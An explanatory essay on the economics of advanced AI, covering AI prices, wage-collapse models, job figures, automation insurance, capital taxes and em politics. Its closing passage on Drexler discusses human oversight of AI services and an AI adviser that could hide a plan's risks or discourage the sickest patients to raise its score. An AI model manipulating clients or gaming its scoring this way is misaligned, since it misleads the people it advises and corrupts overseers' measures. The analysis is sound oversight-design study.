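Here r is the cost of running the service once, D is the cost of developing it, N is the number of times the provider sells it, and m is a markup. Suppose a translation system costs $50 million to develop and 2 cents to run on each document. If the provider translates 5 billion documents, development adds 1 cent to each, and the price before any markup is 3 cents. If it translates only 100 million, that price is 52 cents.

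Suppose a customer would otherwise have paid a human translator $40. If several providers compete, the price stays near 3 cents and the customer keeps almost all of the gain. A provider without rivals could charge $39. If many companies can build a translation system but chips are scarce, chip owners can raise the rent, which raises r, until they collect most of the gain. A hospital with the only records of a rare disease could charge developers who need them a high price, which would raise D.

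Competition can't hold the price at the running cost for long. Two identical providers would undercut each other down to 2 cents, and neither would recover its $50 million. One of them would have to leave the market or offer something different. Services that are expensive to develop therefore tend to have few providers, each with some power over its price.

Customers have so far gained a great deal from falling AI prices. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five AI benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The economist Alex Tabarrok repeats one example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at about 30 cents a question. By the middle of 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same at 0.04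 cents a question.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of AI is falling six times as fast as the price of computing power. Cheaper hardware therefore explains only a small part of the decline. More efficient models must explain much of the rest, and thinner profit margins may also contribute.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell somewhat more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year. They also point out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models. A customer who always buys the newest model may therefore not see any saving.

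Chip makers keep part of the gain. Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects industry data. But Nvidia's margins are relatively high, and some specialised chips would give its customers more performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. While chips remain this scarce, competition between AI developers may pass more of the gain to hardware suppliers than to customers.

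### Human pay while some tasks remain

People can earn more as machines take over their work, as long as output grows fast enough. To see how fast, suppose that an economy consists of many tasks, and that each receives the same fixed share of spending. Machines do a share β of the tasks, and L people do the rest. People then receive the share 1 − β of total output Y, so the average person earns

w = (1 − β)Y/L

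Suppose β is 0.5 and output is $100,000 per person, so that average pay is $50,000. Machines then take over more tasks until β is 0.9. If output has risen fourfold, average pay falls to a tenth of $400,000, or $40,000. If output has risen tenfold, pay rises to $100,000. Output must rise fivefold to keep pay at $50,000, because people's share of the work has fallen to a fifth of what it was. If β then rose to 0.99, output would have to grow another tenfold to keep pay from falling.

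*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an early paper by Hanson, treats AI in general and mentions uploads only as one possible route. Its model ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, starting with those where people's advantage is smallest. The model also includes other capital, but this takes a fixed share of income and doesn't affect the comparison.

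In one of his examples, computers go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% in four years. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years, that output per person grows by 22% a year, and that people's advantage is three times as large in the harder jobs as in the easier ones. Output per person would then reach 2.2 times its starting level after four years. People's share of the jobs would fall to a third of what it was, so the formula implies that their pay would drop by 26%.

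The assumption that each task keeps a fixed share of spending is probably too pessimistic in the early stages. If software makes diagnosis almost free but a hospital still needs human surgeons, surgery will take up a larger share of the hospital's bill. Surgeons could then earn more than the formula implies, as long as they remain scarce.

### Why wages can collapse before machines do everything

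The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) allow for this effect in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* by assuming that tasks complement one another, so that progress in one makes the others more valuable. They also work out how long human workers stay scarce. Workers who lose their tasks to machines move into the remaining tasks, where they compete with the people already doing them. Eventually those tasks have so many workers that some people do just as well by going back to automated work, where they earn what it would cost to use a machine instead.

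If K is the amount of machine labour and L the amount of human labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same work, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

K/(K + L)

The threshold is 50% when there are equal amounts of machine and human labour, and about 91% when there is ten times as much machine labour as human labour. In Korinek and Suh's example of the second case, wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of the tasks. Wages start to fall when machines do around 83%, and eventually drop by roughly 85%. Workers in such an economy could see their pay rise for years and have little warning of the fall.

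More machines therefore raise wages in this model, while the spread of machines to new tasks eventually lowers them. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and simulate four versions:

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
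| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some remain out of reach | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages recover in the last scenario because the economy keeps building machines until people are scarce again in the tasks only they can do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's plainer account of the same scenarios, stresses that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it never reaches every task.

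This scenario could suit Drexler's economy, in which services cover some tasks long before others, but it doesn't suit Hanson's. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson explains that machines very unlike people would leave many jobs that people still did better. But an em is so similar to a person that if it is much better at any job, it is probably better at almost all of them. He compares human workers to horses after the invention of the car, and expects all humans to have to retire quickly. In the formula, β would rise step by step in the services economy but jump almost to 1 in the em economy.

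Society could still reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Hanson's early paper makes a similar exception for service by real humans, which customers may see as a mark of status. In his example, payments for human labour fall from 25% of output to 5%, and the economy doubles every 27 months. If that drop came all at once, pay would fall by 80%, return to its old level after a little over five years, and then keep rising.

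### The ceiling on pay when machines can do every task

If no customer insists on a human, nobody will pay a person more than the same work costs by machine. If software can do an hour of an accountant's work for $2, the accountant can charge at most $2 an hour. An em who costs $1,000 a year and works 12 hours every day costs about 23 cents per hour of work. Even at four times that rate, the top of Hanson's range, an equally productive human engineer would earn only 91 cents an hour.

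Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a ceiling on wages in an economy where AI can do all useful work given enough computing power (compute). Workers with a given skill earn at most the value of the compute needed to replicate the hardest task they do. People still earn something, because compute has other uses and each hour of human work frees some of it.

The ceiling also applies to jobs that nobody has automated. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy needs more of it as it grows, such as producing energy, and "supplementary" if it doesn't, such as hospitality or live performance. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost. If singers' pay rose above that cost, venues would replace them with machines.

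Restrepo disagrees with Korinek and Suh, who allow for jobs that stay human permanently. He argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. A patient might give up her therapist for an AI system that is available at any hour, knows her perfectly and matches the best therapists. This seems plausible for therapy, where the patient wants to get better. It is less convincing for a priest or a live singer, because some people want a human in those roles even if a machine would be better.

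If the cost of AI work keeps falling at the rate Roodman measured, the ceiling on human pay will drop fast. A day's work that needs $500 of computing now would need $38 in a year and $3 in two. But Roodman's rate comes from science test questions, which are much easier to price than a day's work, and chips may run short. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Working around the clock, they would match the hours of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The world has more than three billion workers, so if these agents learned to do every job tomorrow, employers would bid against one another for chips, and the ceiling would start out high. Epoch AI thinks the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, which would remove the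 shortage if those models were good enough.

In Restrepo's model, whether wages change gradually or suddenly depends on whether compute or software is scarce. When compute is scarce, firms automate a task only once it becomes worthwhile, and wages change gradually. If compute is plentiful and only better software is missing, firms automate each task as soon as they can. Pay for a skill then drops suddenly when firms automate the last task that uses it, because workers with that skill have no other task to move to.

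### Why economists disagree about how low pay would go

Korinek and Suh describe full automation as a collapse in wages, and their starting values imply that pay ends at a little over a third of its original level. Restrepo finds that total wages are at least as high as before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He imagines a small but representative group of workers who move to a zone without AGI, where they produce as people did before and could earn their old wages. If markets are efficient, they must earn at least as much outside the zone, because otherwise the economy could produce more by moving them in. This result applies only to total wages, so particular workers can still earn less.

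The two results conflict less than they seem to, because their starting points differ. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. Korinek and Suh begin with workers who already have plenty of machines, which makes human labour scarce and valuable. In their model, workers without any machines would earn exactly what workers earn after full automation. Korinek and Suh's starting point is more realistic for someone with a job today, so Restrepo's result is less reassuring than it first appears.

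Hanson's early paper is more pessimistic about wages than either, because he assumes that computers keep getting cheaper compared with everything else. Human pay eventually falls almost as fast as the price of computers, and might well end up below what people need to survive. If computer prices halve every two years, a wage tied to them falls by 97% in a decade. Pay stops falling in the other two models. Korinek and Suh assume that a machine always costs the same amount of other goods to make. In Restrepo's model, compute keeps its value because adding more of it eventually increases total output in proportion.

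Barnett, who has bet against Hanson on the arrival of ems, gives a different reason why pay might keep falling. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that resources which investment can't expand, such as land, would hold down wages as well as growth. His model is

Y = A L<sup>a</sup> K<sup>b</sup>

where L includes AGI workers and a + b is less than 1 because of the missing resources. The wage, which is the extra output from one more worker, is

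w = a A L<sup>a−1</sup> K<sup>b</sup>

If a + b is 0.9, doubling both the workers and the capital lowers the wage by about 7%, and ten doublings cut it in half. In Hanson's em economy, which doubles every month, the wage would halve in ten months unless technology improved. Productivity A would have to rise by about 7% with every doubling to keep the wage steady.

Barnett thinks innovation could easily keep human wages above subsistence for many years, and that AGI might raise wages in the meantime. But he doubts productivity can grow forever. Growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

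In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce again. AGI workers would remove this protection, since they could keep working for less than a person needs to buy food. They could also raise food prices by competing with farms for land. Barnett rejects the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Comparative advantage means people and AGI can both gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that people's gains will cover the cost of food.

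Korinek and Suh's version with scarce minerals supports Barnett. If 10% of income goes to the owners of a fixed resource, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the level of machines' earnings after about 25, even though there are always some tasks machines can't do. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails when other resources are scarce, because people in his zone without AGI would have to bid for land and energy. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

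Over the next decade or two, the falling cost of AI work seems a more serious threat to pay than a shortage of land. That cost is already falling, and a worker whose wage ceiling drops 13-fold can't wait for general productivity to catch up. The shortage of land matters more in the long run, or in an economy that doubles every month. None of these models implies that people must starve, since people can also live on income other than wages, as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) emphasise in *Life after work*.

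### What has happened to jobs so far

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

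This increase is large enough to change whether a client should try an AI before hiring a freelancer. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project and an AI attempt costs $80, including the time to check it. A client who tries the AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails would pay an average of $665 at a 2.5% success rate, which is more than the freelancer alone would cost, and $432 at 41.3%. At these prices, trying the AI first saves money once it succeeds more than about 13% of the time, so a modest improvement in ability can suddenly change demand for freelancers.

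The index does not measure β, because freelance projects come with a brief and end with a file, while many jobs involve physical work or responsibilities that nobody has written down. In November 2026, Epoch AI's staff gave six models, including Fable 5.2, tasks from their own work, and none met the standard they expect of an employee. But in a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does some work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

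Employment figures are consistent with some loss of office jobs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

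The report treats AI as a possible cause and doesn't establish how much of the gap it explains. The size of the gap depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. Employers could also have recruited fewer office workers because interest rates rose or because they had hired too many people during the pandemic. The decline began two and a half years before the best agent managed even 2.5% of freelance projects, which is evidence against a simple explanation that AI replaced workers. Employers may still have hired less because AI made their existing staff faster, or because they expected AI to improve.

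These figures also measure jobs, while the models in this section mostly predict pay. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone keeps working after the collapse, at a much lower wage. Real employers seldom cut current employees' wages, so if office work loses value, the first sign might be that graduates can't find jobs.

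## How people live once they cannot earn wages

Hanson expects biological humans in the em era to live on what they own, much as retired people do now. Employers will rent an em for less than a person needs to live on, but humans start the era owning everything from which the em economy grows, including real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. The ems crowd into a few dense cities, while humans live far away in what the introduction to *The Age of Em* calls "a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments". Caplan, writing on Econlib, called such people "true rentiers", people who live entirely on income from property.

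### Richer every month, with a smaller share

Hanson predicts that total human wealth will rise fast while the human fraction of all wealth falls. To see how both can happen, suppose that the economy doubles every month, as he assumes, and that human assets double every 1.2 months. The second figure is only an illustration. In a year the economy doubles 12 times and human assets double 10 times:

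economy: 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 times larger

human wealth: 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times larger

human share: 1,024/4,096 = a quarter of what it was

If humans began with 90% of all wealth, their share would fall to 22.5% after one year and about 5.6% after two, when Hanson expects the era to end. But their assets would have grown about a millionfold by then.

Ordinary spending could explain the whole gap between the growth of human wealth and the growth of the economy. Suppose a woman has $10,000 invested and it doubles to $20,000 in a month. If she spends $2,180 of that, about 11%, she keeps $17,820. At that rate her wealth doubles every 1.2 months instead of every month. A clan of ems that reinvested everything would keep up with the economy, so the human share can shrink even if ems respect human property.

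Caplan thought this outcome deserved much more space in the book. In his rejoinder on Econlib, he called it "bizarre" to say that very little happens to people who become fabulously wealthy and stop working almost overnight. He asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of status, party politics and religion. He also disliked Hanson's description of humans as marginalised, arguing that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. Hanson replied that he had borrowed the language of people at his talks, who minded humans losing their central role even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world for a while.

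Hanson gives a better answer in his chapter on humans. They live through only days while a typical em lives through years, so they have no time to change much and their world looks mostly as it did before. The exceptions are changes from outside, such as wars, new products, and sudden movements in wages, interest rates and land rents. The short time also answers Caplan's question about children, since the economy would double nine times during a pregnancy. But losing all wages is one of those outside changes, and for most people it would be among the largest events of their lives.

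### People who own nothing

Hanson and Caplan both write about humans as a group, but a thousandfold increase in wealth does not help a person who starts with none. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, updated in January 2026. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half of the population hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel consider cheap houses almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy because they don't help produce computers, robots or energy.

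When money doubles every month, a small difference in starting savings can decide whether someone gets rich or goes hungry. Suppose two people each need $2,000 at the end of every month and have all their savings invested in the em economy. One starts with $2,100. She has $2,200 left after paying for the first month and about $411,600 after a year. The other starts with $1,900. He has $1,800 left after the first month and $400 after the fourth, so he can't pay for the fifth.

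Growth this fast makes retirement very cheap for anyone who invests early enough. At a return of 5% a year, however, the same $2,000 a month would require $480,000 in savings. If Drexler's AI services eliminate wages without raising returns much, far more people would have too little saved to live on in his economy than in Hanson's.

### Insurance against the end of jobs

Hanson advises people to diversify away from wages. He told MIT IDE that the em revolution could unfold within five years once it begins, so everyone should have assets or insurance beforehand.

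An ordinary insurer could not safely sell this cover, because all its customers would claim at once. If 160 million American workers each had a $30,000 policy, their claims would total $4.8 trillion. Hanson's plan in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* (Overcoming Bias) avoids this problem by setting the assets aside in advance.

The plan starts with a global fund, A, that holds stocks, bonds and real estate. It also needs a precise definition of the event, E. Hanson suggests that labour force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, by some date D. Each share in the fund is then split into two certificates. One turns into a full share if E happens by date D, and the other turns into a full share if it doesn't. Since exactly one of them will pay, their prices must add up to the price of the share:

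p(A) = p(A if E) + p(A if not E)

Suppose a share costs $100. A worker pays $5 for a certificate that delivers the share if the jobs disappear, and an investor pays the other $95 for a certificate that delivers the $100 share if the jobs remain. The plan can pay every worker at once because the fund already holds everything it owes.

Hanson adds that everyone could use the price ratio p(A if E)/p(A) as a warning of how likely the event was. The ratio is close to the event's probability only if the fund would be worth about the same whether or not E happened. If investors thought E had a 5% chance and would make the fund ten times as valuable, the certificate would cost about 34% of the price of a share.

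Hanson puts the cost of insurance at about $300 a year for a worker who earns $30,000 and faces a 1% risk each year. But $300 is a fair premium for only a single payment of $30,000, or one year's wages. To replace her wages permanently at a 5% return, the worker would need $600,000, and a fair premium would be $6,000 a year, a fifth of her pay. In an economy that doubles every month, $30,000 would be plenty. Hanson's estimate therefore suits his own forecast much better than a slower transition.

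The definition of E also misses some cases. In Korinek and Suh's model, people keep working after wages collapse, so participation would not fall and the certificates would pay nothing. A second trigger based on total wages would help in this case. A decline spread over 12 years would also not count as E. A fund that holds only public companies could also miss much of the growth that is supposed to pay for everyone's retirement, because private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel.

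Workers could buy certificates gradually, but someone who spends her whole wage on food and rent can't afford even a fair premium. Hanson suggests that technology firms could buy certificates for their employees, and cities or regions for their citizens. He warns them not to rely on taxing some local people to support others, since a whole region may lose its income at once. Regulations may currently prevent workers from buying the certificates, and Hanson says he has not yet persuaded anyone worried about AI to pursue the idea. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson answered that there will be less damage if more people are insured.

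A government could cover people who can't pay. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes public insurance to give displaced workers financial stability and retraining. It says existing schemes may fail because they depend on contributions from workers and employers. For example, if 100 workers earn $50,000 each and contribute 10%, they can pay 20 unemployed people $25,000 each. If half the workers then lose their jobs, the remaining 50 can pay the 70 unemployed only about $3,600 each. Korinek told Clearer Thinking that about two-thirds of output now goes to pay labour. To survive the loss of most of that income, a public scheme would need to tax something other than wages.

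### Abundance and the incentive to share

Drexler has written much less about how people would live. In section 14.6 of his report, he observes that one person's service may threaten another's employment, business, privacy or military security. He leaves the remedy to politics, law and economics, because both those who cause the disruption and those who suffer from it may have legitimate interests.

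He came closer to an answer in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk about why great abundance should make sharing easier. He imagines two parties dividing a stock of resources. Suppose each starts with half a unit. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90%, the other falls from 0.5 units to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party with 100 units, 200 times what it had.

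For illustration, Drexler measures benefit by the logarithm of resources, so that every doubling is worth the same. On this measure, an equal split of the thousandfold expansion gives each party a gain of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Taking 90% instead of half adds only ln 1.8, or about 0.59. If a party that tries to take 90% and fails ends up with only its original half unit, the attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above

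6.9/(6.9 + 0.59) ≈ 92%

With growth of 50%, the same calculation gives 41%. Drexler concludes that a party facing a very large expansion does best to aim for a division that the others consider reasonably fair. He also says that poverty could end without any change in relative wealth, with billionaires building starships and the global poor having only orbital spacecraft.

The argument works for parties that can resist. A country with an army can make a grab risky, and one of Drexler's 2025 essays in *AI Prospects* covers the dangers of an AI arms race. An unemployed cleaner can't threaten to strike, so the owners of the machines risk little by leaving her out. In *Paretotopian goal alignment* (2024), Drexler restates the claim as one about reduced incentives for greed and conflict, which don't guarantee anyone an income.

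Abundance does make support cheap. Paying eight billion people $10,000 a year would cost $80 trillion, which is most of the world's present output. After output had doubled 12 times, the same payments would take about 0.02% of it. Owners who care about comfort would hardly notice a tax of that size, but those who care about their rank, or about accumulating wealth for its own sake, might still resist larger ones. In a June 2026 episode of his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel discussed this possibility with Trammell and another economist, Alex Imas.

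### Clients, overseers and baristas

People keep two roles in Drexler's economy. As clients they decide what they want from the services, and as overseers they guide and check the work. Clients must already have money, and although overseers may earn some, the amount of oversight need not grow with the economy. Drexler notes that supervising a single machine might be intolerable if it needed human advice in each new situation, but the burden becomes acceptably small when many machines share what they learn. If 10,000 situations each require an hour of advice, the work would occupy about five people for a year, whether the fleet has a thousand machines or a million. Such work could pay a few experts very well, but it couldn't support most of the population.

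People could also work for one another. The podcast discussion *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) gives the examples of a ballerina and a barista whose customers want a human. But when people buy machine-made goods, their money goes to the machine economy, and machines don't spend it on human services because they have no preference for humans.

The size of this leak limits what such jobs can pay. Suppose that the people of a town receive $100 in investment income and spend 20% of all their income on one another's services. The baristas and dancers receive $20, of which they spend $4 on other human services, and so on. Their total pay is

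$20/(1 − 0.2) = $25

If nobody in the town owned investments, nobody would have the first $20 to pass on. Work for other humans can spread income from capital to people who own none, but only if someone in the town receives that income to begin with.

### Taxing capital or sharing it

Trammell and Patel argue that if machines could do all the work and governments did nothing, almost all income would go to owners. They say the accumulation of capital partly corrected itself in the past, because it lowered returns and raised wages, but that this correction stops once machines can run machines.

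Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If nobody earned wages and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth. The highest Gini coefficient on record for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing after wages disappear, because the rich save more and can invest in private firms that are closed to small investors. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their cheap labour more productive.

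Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world. Such a tax would no longer discourage hard work, but it would discourage the saving that would then drive growth. If only one country raised the tax, owners would also have a reason to invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new money into the other. At a return of 5% a year, the second country would hold twice as much of her capital as the first after around a decade. In an economy that doubled every month, like Hanson's, this would take about 18 days. A tax that one country could enforce today might therefore need a world agreement in Hanson's economy.

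Several other policies avoid part of this problem:

- A flat tax on consumption, paid back in equal amounts to everyone, would not discourage saving, but ownership would still become concentrated.
- Land can't move abroad, so a land tax wouldn't drive it away. Natural resources earn only about 5% of income, however, which limits what the tax can raise.
- Governments could tax large inheritances and add to small ones. This would probably reduce saving less than a tax on living owners, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind.
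- Banks could pool small savings and invest them where only large investors can now, and governments could make it easier for fast-growing firms to go public.
- The state could own all capital and pay citizens an income, while AI managers went on competing with one another.

Trammell and Patel judge these policies mainly by whether they limit inequality, and they consider a tax on natural resources insufficient for that. Preventing destitution is easier. If world output per person rose tenfold from about $14,000, 5% of it, shared equally, would give everyone $7,000 a year.

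*The Intelligence Curse* argues that powerful people will lose their incentive to support the rest once production no longer depends on them. It proposes technology that keeps people economically relevant, along with stronger democratic institutions. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to preserve the need for human labour permanently, because the higher wages rise, the more profitable it becomes to replace workers. Barnett and colleagues, who write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, compare the end of jobs to the end of child labour. Automation made society rich enough to send children to school, and rich countries already spend a lot on people who don't work. The comparison shows that societies can change their minds about who should work, but children have parents who want to support them, and today's pensioners rely on taxes that workers pay.

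A commenter under Trammell and Patel's essay doubts that humans would keep the capital at all, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets, AIs would understand them better than human investors, and no index fund could track them all. If so, Hanson's diversified portfolios would fail along with the fortunes of today's rich. The growth of private firms gives this argument some support, though it doesn't show that AIs would become the owners.

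### When the workers own themselves

If someone owns an AI service, its earnings belong to the owner, and a government can tax the owner. It is less clear whether ems would be property. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that Caplan expects ems to start as slaves, because most people and legal systems wouldn't see them as human. Hanson replies that the first scans destroy the brain, so either the people being scanned expect decent treatment as ems or someone has killed them against their will.

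Remedies based on capital would work in much the same way whether or not ems are free, because either way an em earns little more than the cost of her hardware and power. These remedies include shares in the companies that supply hardware and power, Hanson's certificates, and taxes on chips or land. A tax on the wages of free ems would raise little. An em who can barely cover her costs can't pay it unless her wage goes up, and employers would then create fewer ems.

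Free ems could also save, and Hanson expects clans to become units of finance. A clan that reinvests more of its income than humans do would own a growing share of the economy, so self-ownership would probably make the human share fall faster. Clans of self-owning ems would also keep the high wages earned in the first years, before competition lowers them. If humans owned the early ems instead, that money would go to the owners, and taxes could spread it more widely.

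An equal payment to every person depends more than any other remedy on the legal status of ems. If the payment were $10,000 a year and an em cost $1,000 to run, a clan could make idle copies and keep $9,000 from each until the money ran out. The government would have to restrict the payment to biological humans or give each clan a single payment regardless of its size. Ems would then receive almost none of the payments, although they did nearly all the work. How long such a rule could last would depend partly on whether ems could vote.

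## Who makes the decisions

In the emulation economy, ems run the courts, firms and cities, and biological humans have little influence over them. In the services economy, Drexler expects people to stay in charge by choosing what AI does and checking the results. In both economies, machines can act much faster than people can review what they do.

### Law and politics among ems

Hanson expects clans to act as units of politics and legal liability as well as finance. He expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families, or even an identical twin. If an em engineer's bridge collapsed, the county could claim damages from the engineer's clan, which would have millions of members and a reputation to protect.

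Em courts also have better evidence than ours. Ems often save copies of themselves, so a court could question a copy of the engineer saved just before she signed the drawings to find out what she knew. The police can send a spur to search private files and report only violations of the law. Hanson thinks that if em law becomes more efficient, it may use prison less and rely more on methods that now seem odd, such as blackmail and betting on trial outcomes.

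Em cities are city-states, and they can allocate space and utilities by auction instead of through planning offices. A firm might make a single bid for a floor near the centre and the cooling it needs, and offer nothing for either alone. For larger choices, a city can use a decision market, in which speculators bet on what will happen if the city chooses a particular option.

Suppose a city is considering a second cooling system. Some traders buy and sell shares in the city's future income on condition that it builds the system, and others trade on condition that it doesn't. The city later cancels all trades on the option it rejects. If the shares cost $104 with the system and $101 without it, the city builds the system. Anyone who knows the design is faulty can make money by selling the $104 shares, which lowers the price and warns the city.

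Hanson thinks competing cities and clans may commit to following decision markets, judging success by profit or long-term influence. A city that measures only profit will consider nearby humans only as far as they affect profit. Humans own most of the capital at the start, so they could insist on a different measure, but they would have to do so early.

Elections are harder to adapt. Hanson says that one vote per em works badly. If an em costs $1,000 a year to run, a clan can add a voter for election day for $2.74. He considers speed-weighted voting feasible, although it requires intrusive monitoring. A kilo-em, which costs about 1,000 times as much to run as an em at human speed, would then have 1,000 times the vote, so a clan would gain no votes by dividing its hardware among more ems. If biological humans voted under the same rule, they would have about 0.1% of the votes in a city with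 equal numbers of humans and kilo-ems.

Strong rulers are also more practical among ems, because a ruler can run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies of herself, called spurs. Shifting coalitions of clans may still dominate city politics and make lobbying expensive. Em speeds tend to cluster at levels about eight times apart, and faster ems have higher status. Biological humans would be more than three levels below a typical kilo-em worker, who runs about a thousand times as fast as a human.

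Hanson expects ems to feel grateful to humans but not to respect them. Few humans would live where ems make the important decisions, because em cities are very hot and, according to Reason, ems don't want to waste space on people's physical needs. Hanson recommends mixing human and em institutions, but he says little about what human governments would do during the em era.

### A week that lasts 19 years

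A kilo-em experiences 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, in one human week. Ordinary human delays therefore become very long:

| Human delay | Time for a kilo-em | Size of the economy afterwards, if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 6 weeks | 1.001 times |
| One day | 2.7 years | 1.02 times |
| One week | 19 years | 1.17 times |
| Six months | 500 years | 64 times |

Suppose a team of kilo-ems must get a human official's approval after every subjective month of work. The team finishes the month's work in 43 minutes. If W is the time it spends working and R is the time the official takes to review the result, the team works for this share of the time:

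W/(W + R)

If the review takes a day, the team works only 3% of the time. For the team to spend no more than 10% of its time waiting, the official would have to review each month of work in less than five minutes, which is enough time to read a summary and sign it.

While a team of ems waits for human approval, the firm can pause it and use the hardware for something else, so the wait need not waste much money. But it still delays the project, and a city that doesn't ask for human approval can get ahead. So human approval soon becomes either a formality or a long delay.

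People would keep more influence over slow physical projects. If a bridge's foundations take three weeks to set, an official can spend two weeks studying the plans for the deck without delaying anyone. People could also set rules in advance, but if a legislature took six months to amend a law, kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than humans, would live under the old version for 500 subjective years.

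A person might instead appoint an em to represent her. If later scans leave the brain intact, it could be an em of herself. After a week at kilo-em speed, however, her representative would have aged 19 years and spent them among other ems. She could run it at human speed to keep it similar to her, but then it would think only as fast as she does.

### How people direct AI services

Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved in AI research. They participate if the work can't continue until they act. They guide it by setting objectives and judging results, and they monitor it by watching things like information flows and resource use, so that they can intervene if something looks dangerous. Only participation necessarily slows the work. For example, the people in charge of a translation project could tell the system to concentrate on legal documents, and stop it if it used far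 more computing power than expected, without having to approve each experiment.

This argument applies to basic research, which produces algorithms and training methods that need not affect the outside world directly. Drexler excludes applications, many of which he says will need extensive human involvement. The argument therefore doesn't show that people can supervise a hospital or an army without slowing it down.

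For applications, he relies partly on separating development from use, so that developers can test each component before it is used. For example, they can check how well a model predicts human disapproval without wondering whether a larger agent is using it to deceive them. Once the components are in use, several systems can propose solutions while others criticise those solutions or try to make them fail.

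People also need advice that isn't designed to manipulate them. Suppose a client accepts an AI adviser's plan with probability a, and the plan then produces a benefit v. If the client rejects the plan, nothing changes. The expected benefit is

a × v

If an adviser's score is a × v, where a is the chance that the client accepts a plan and v is the plan's value if accepted, the adviser can raise the score by improving the plan or by making the client more likely to accept it. For a plan worth $10 million, hiding the risks might raise the chance of acceptance from 50% to 90% and the score from $5 million to $9 million. Drexler proposes scoring the adviser on v alone. Manipulating the client then doesn't raise the score, because v doesn't depend on a.

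This solution works only if the clients who accept are like those who refuse. If developers score a medical adviser on the patients who agree to surgery, the adviser can raise its average by discouraging the sickest from having it. Drexler himself warns of a different problem, that developers competing for customers may do better with appealing advice than with good advice.

### Fast tactics and slow strategy

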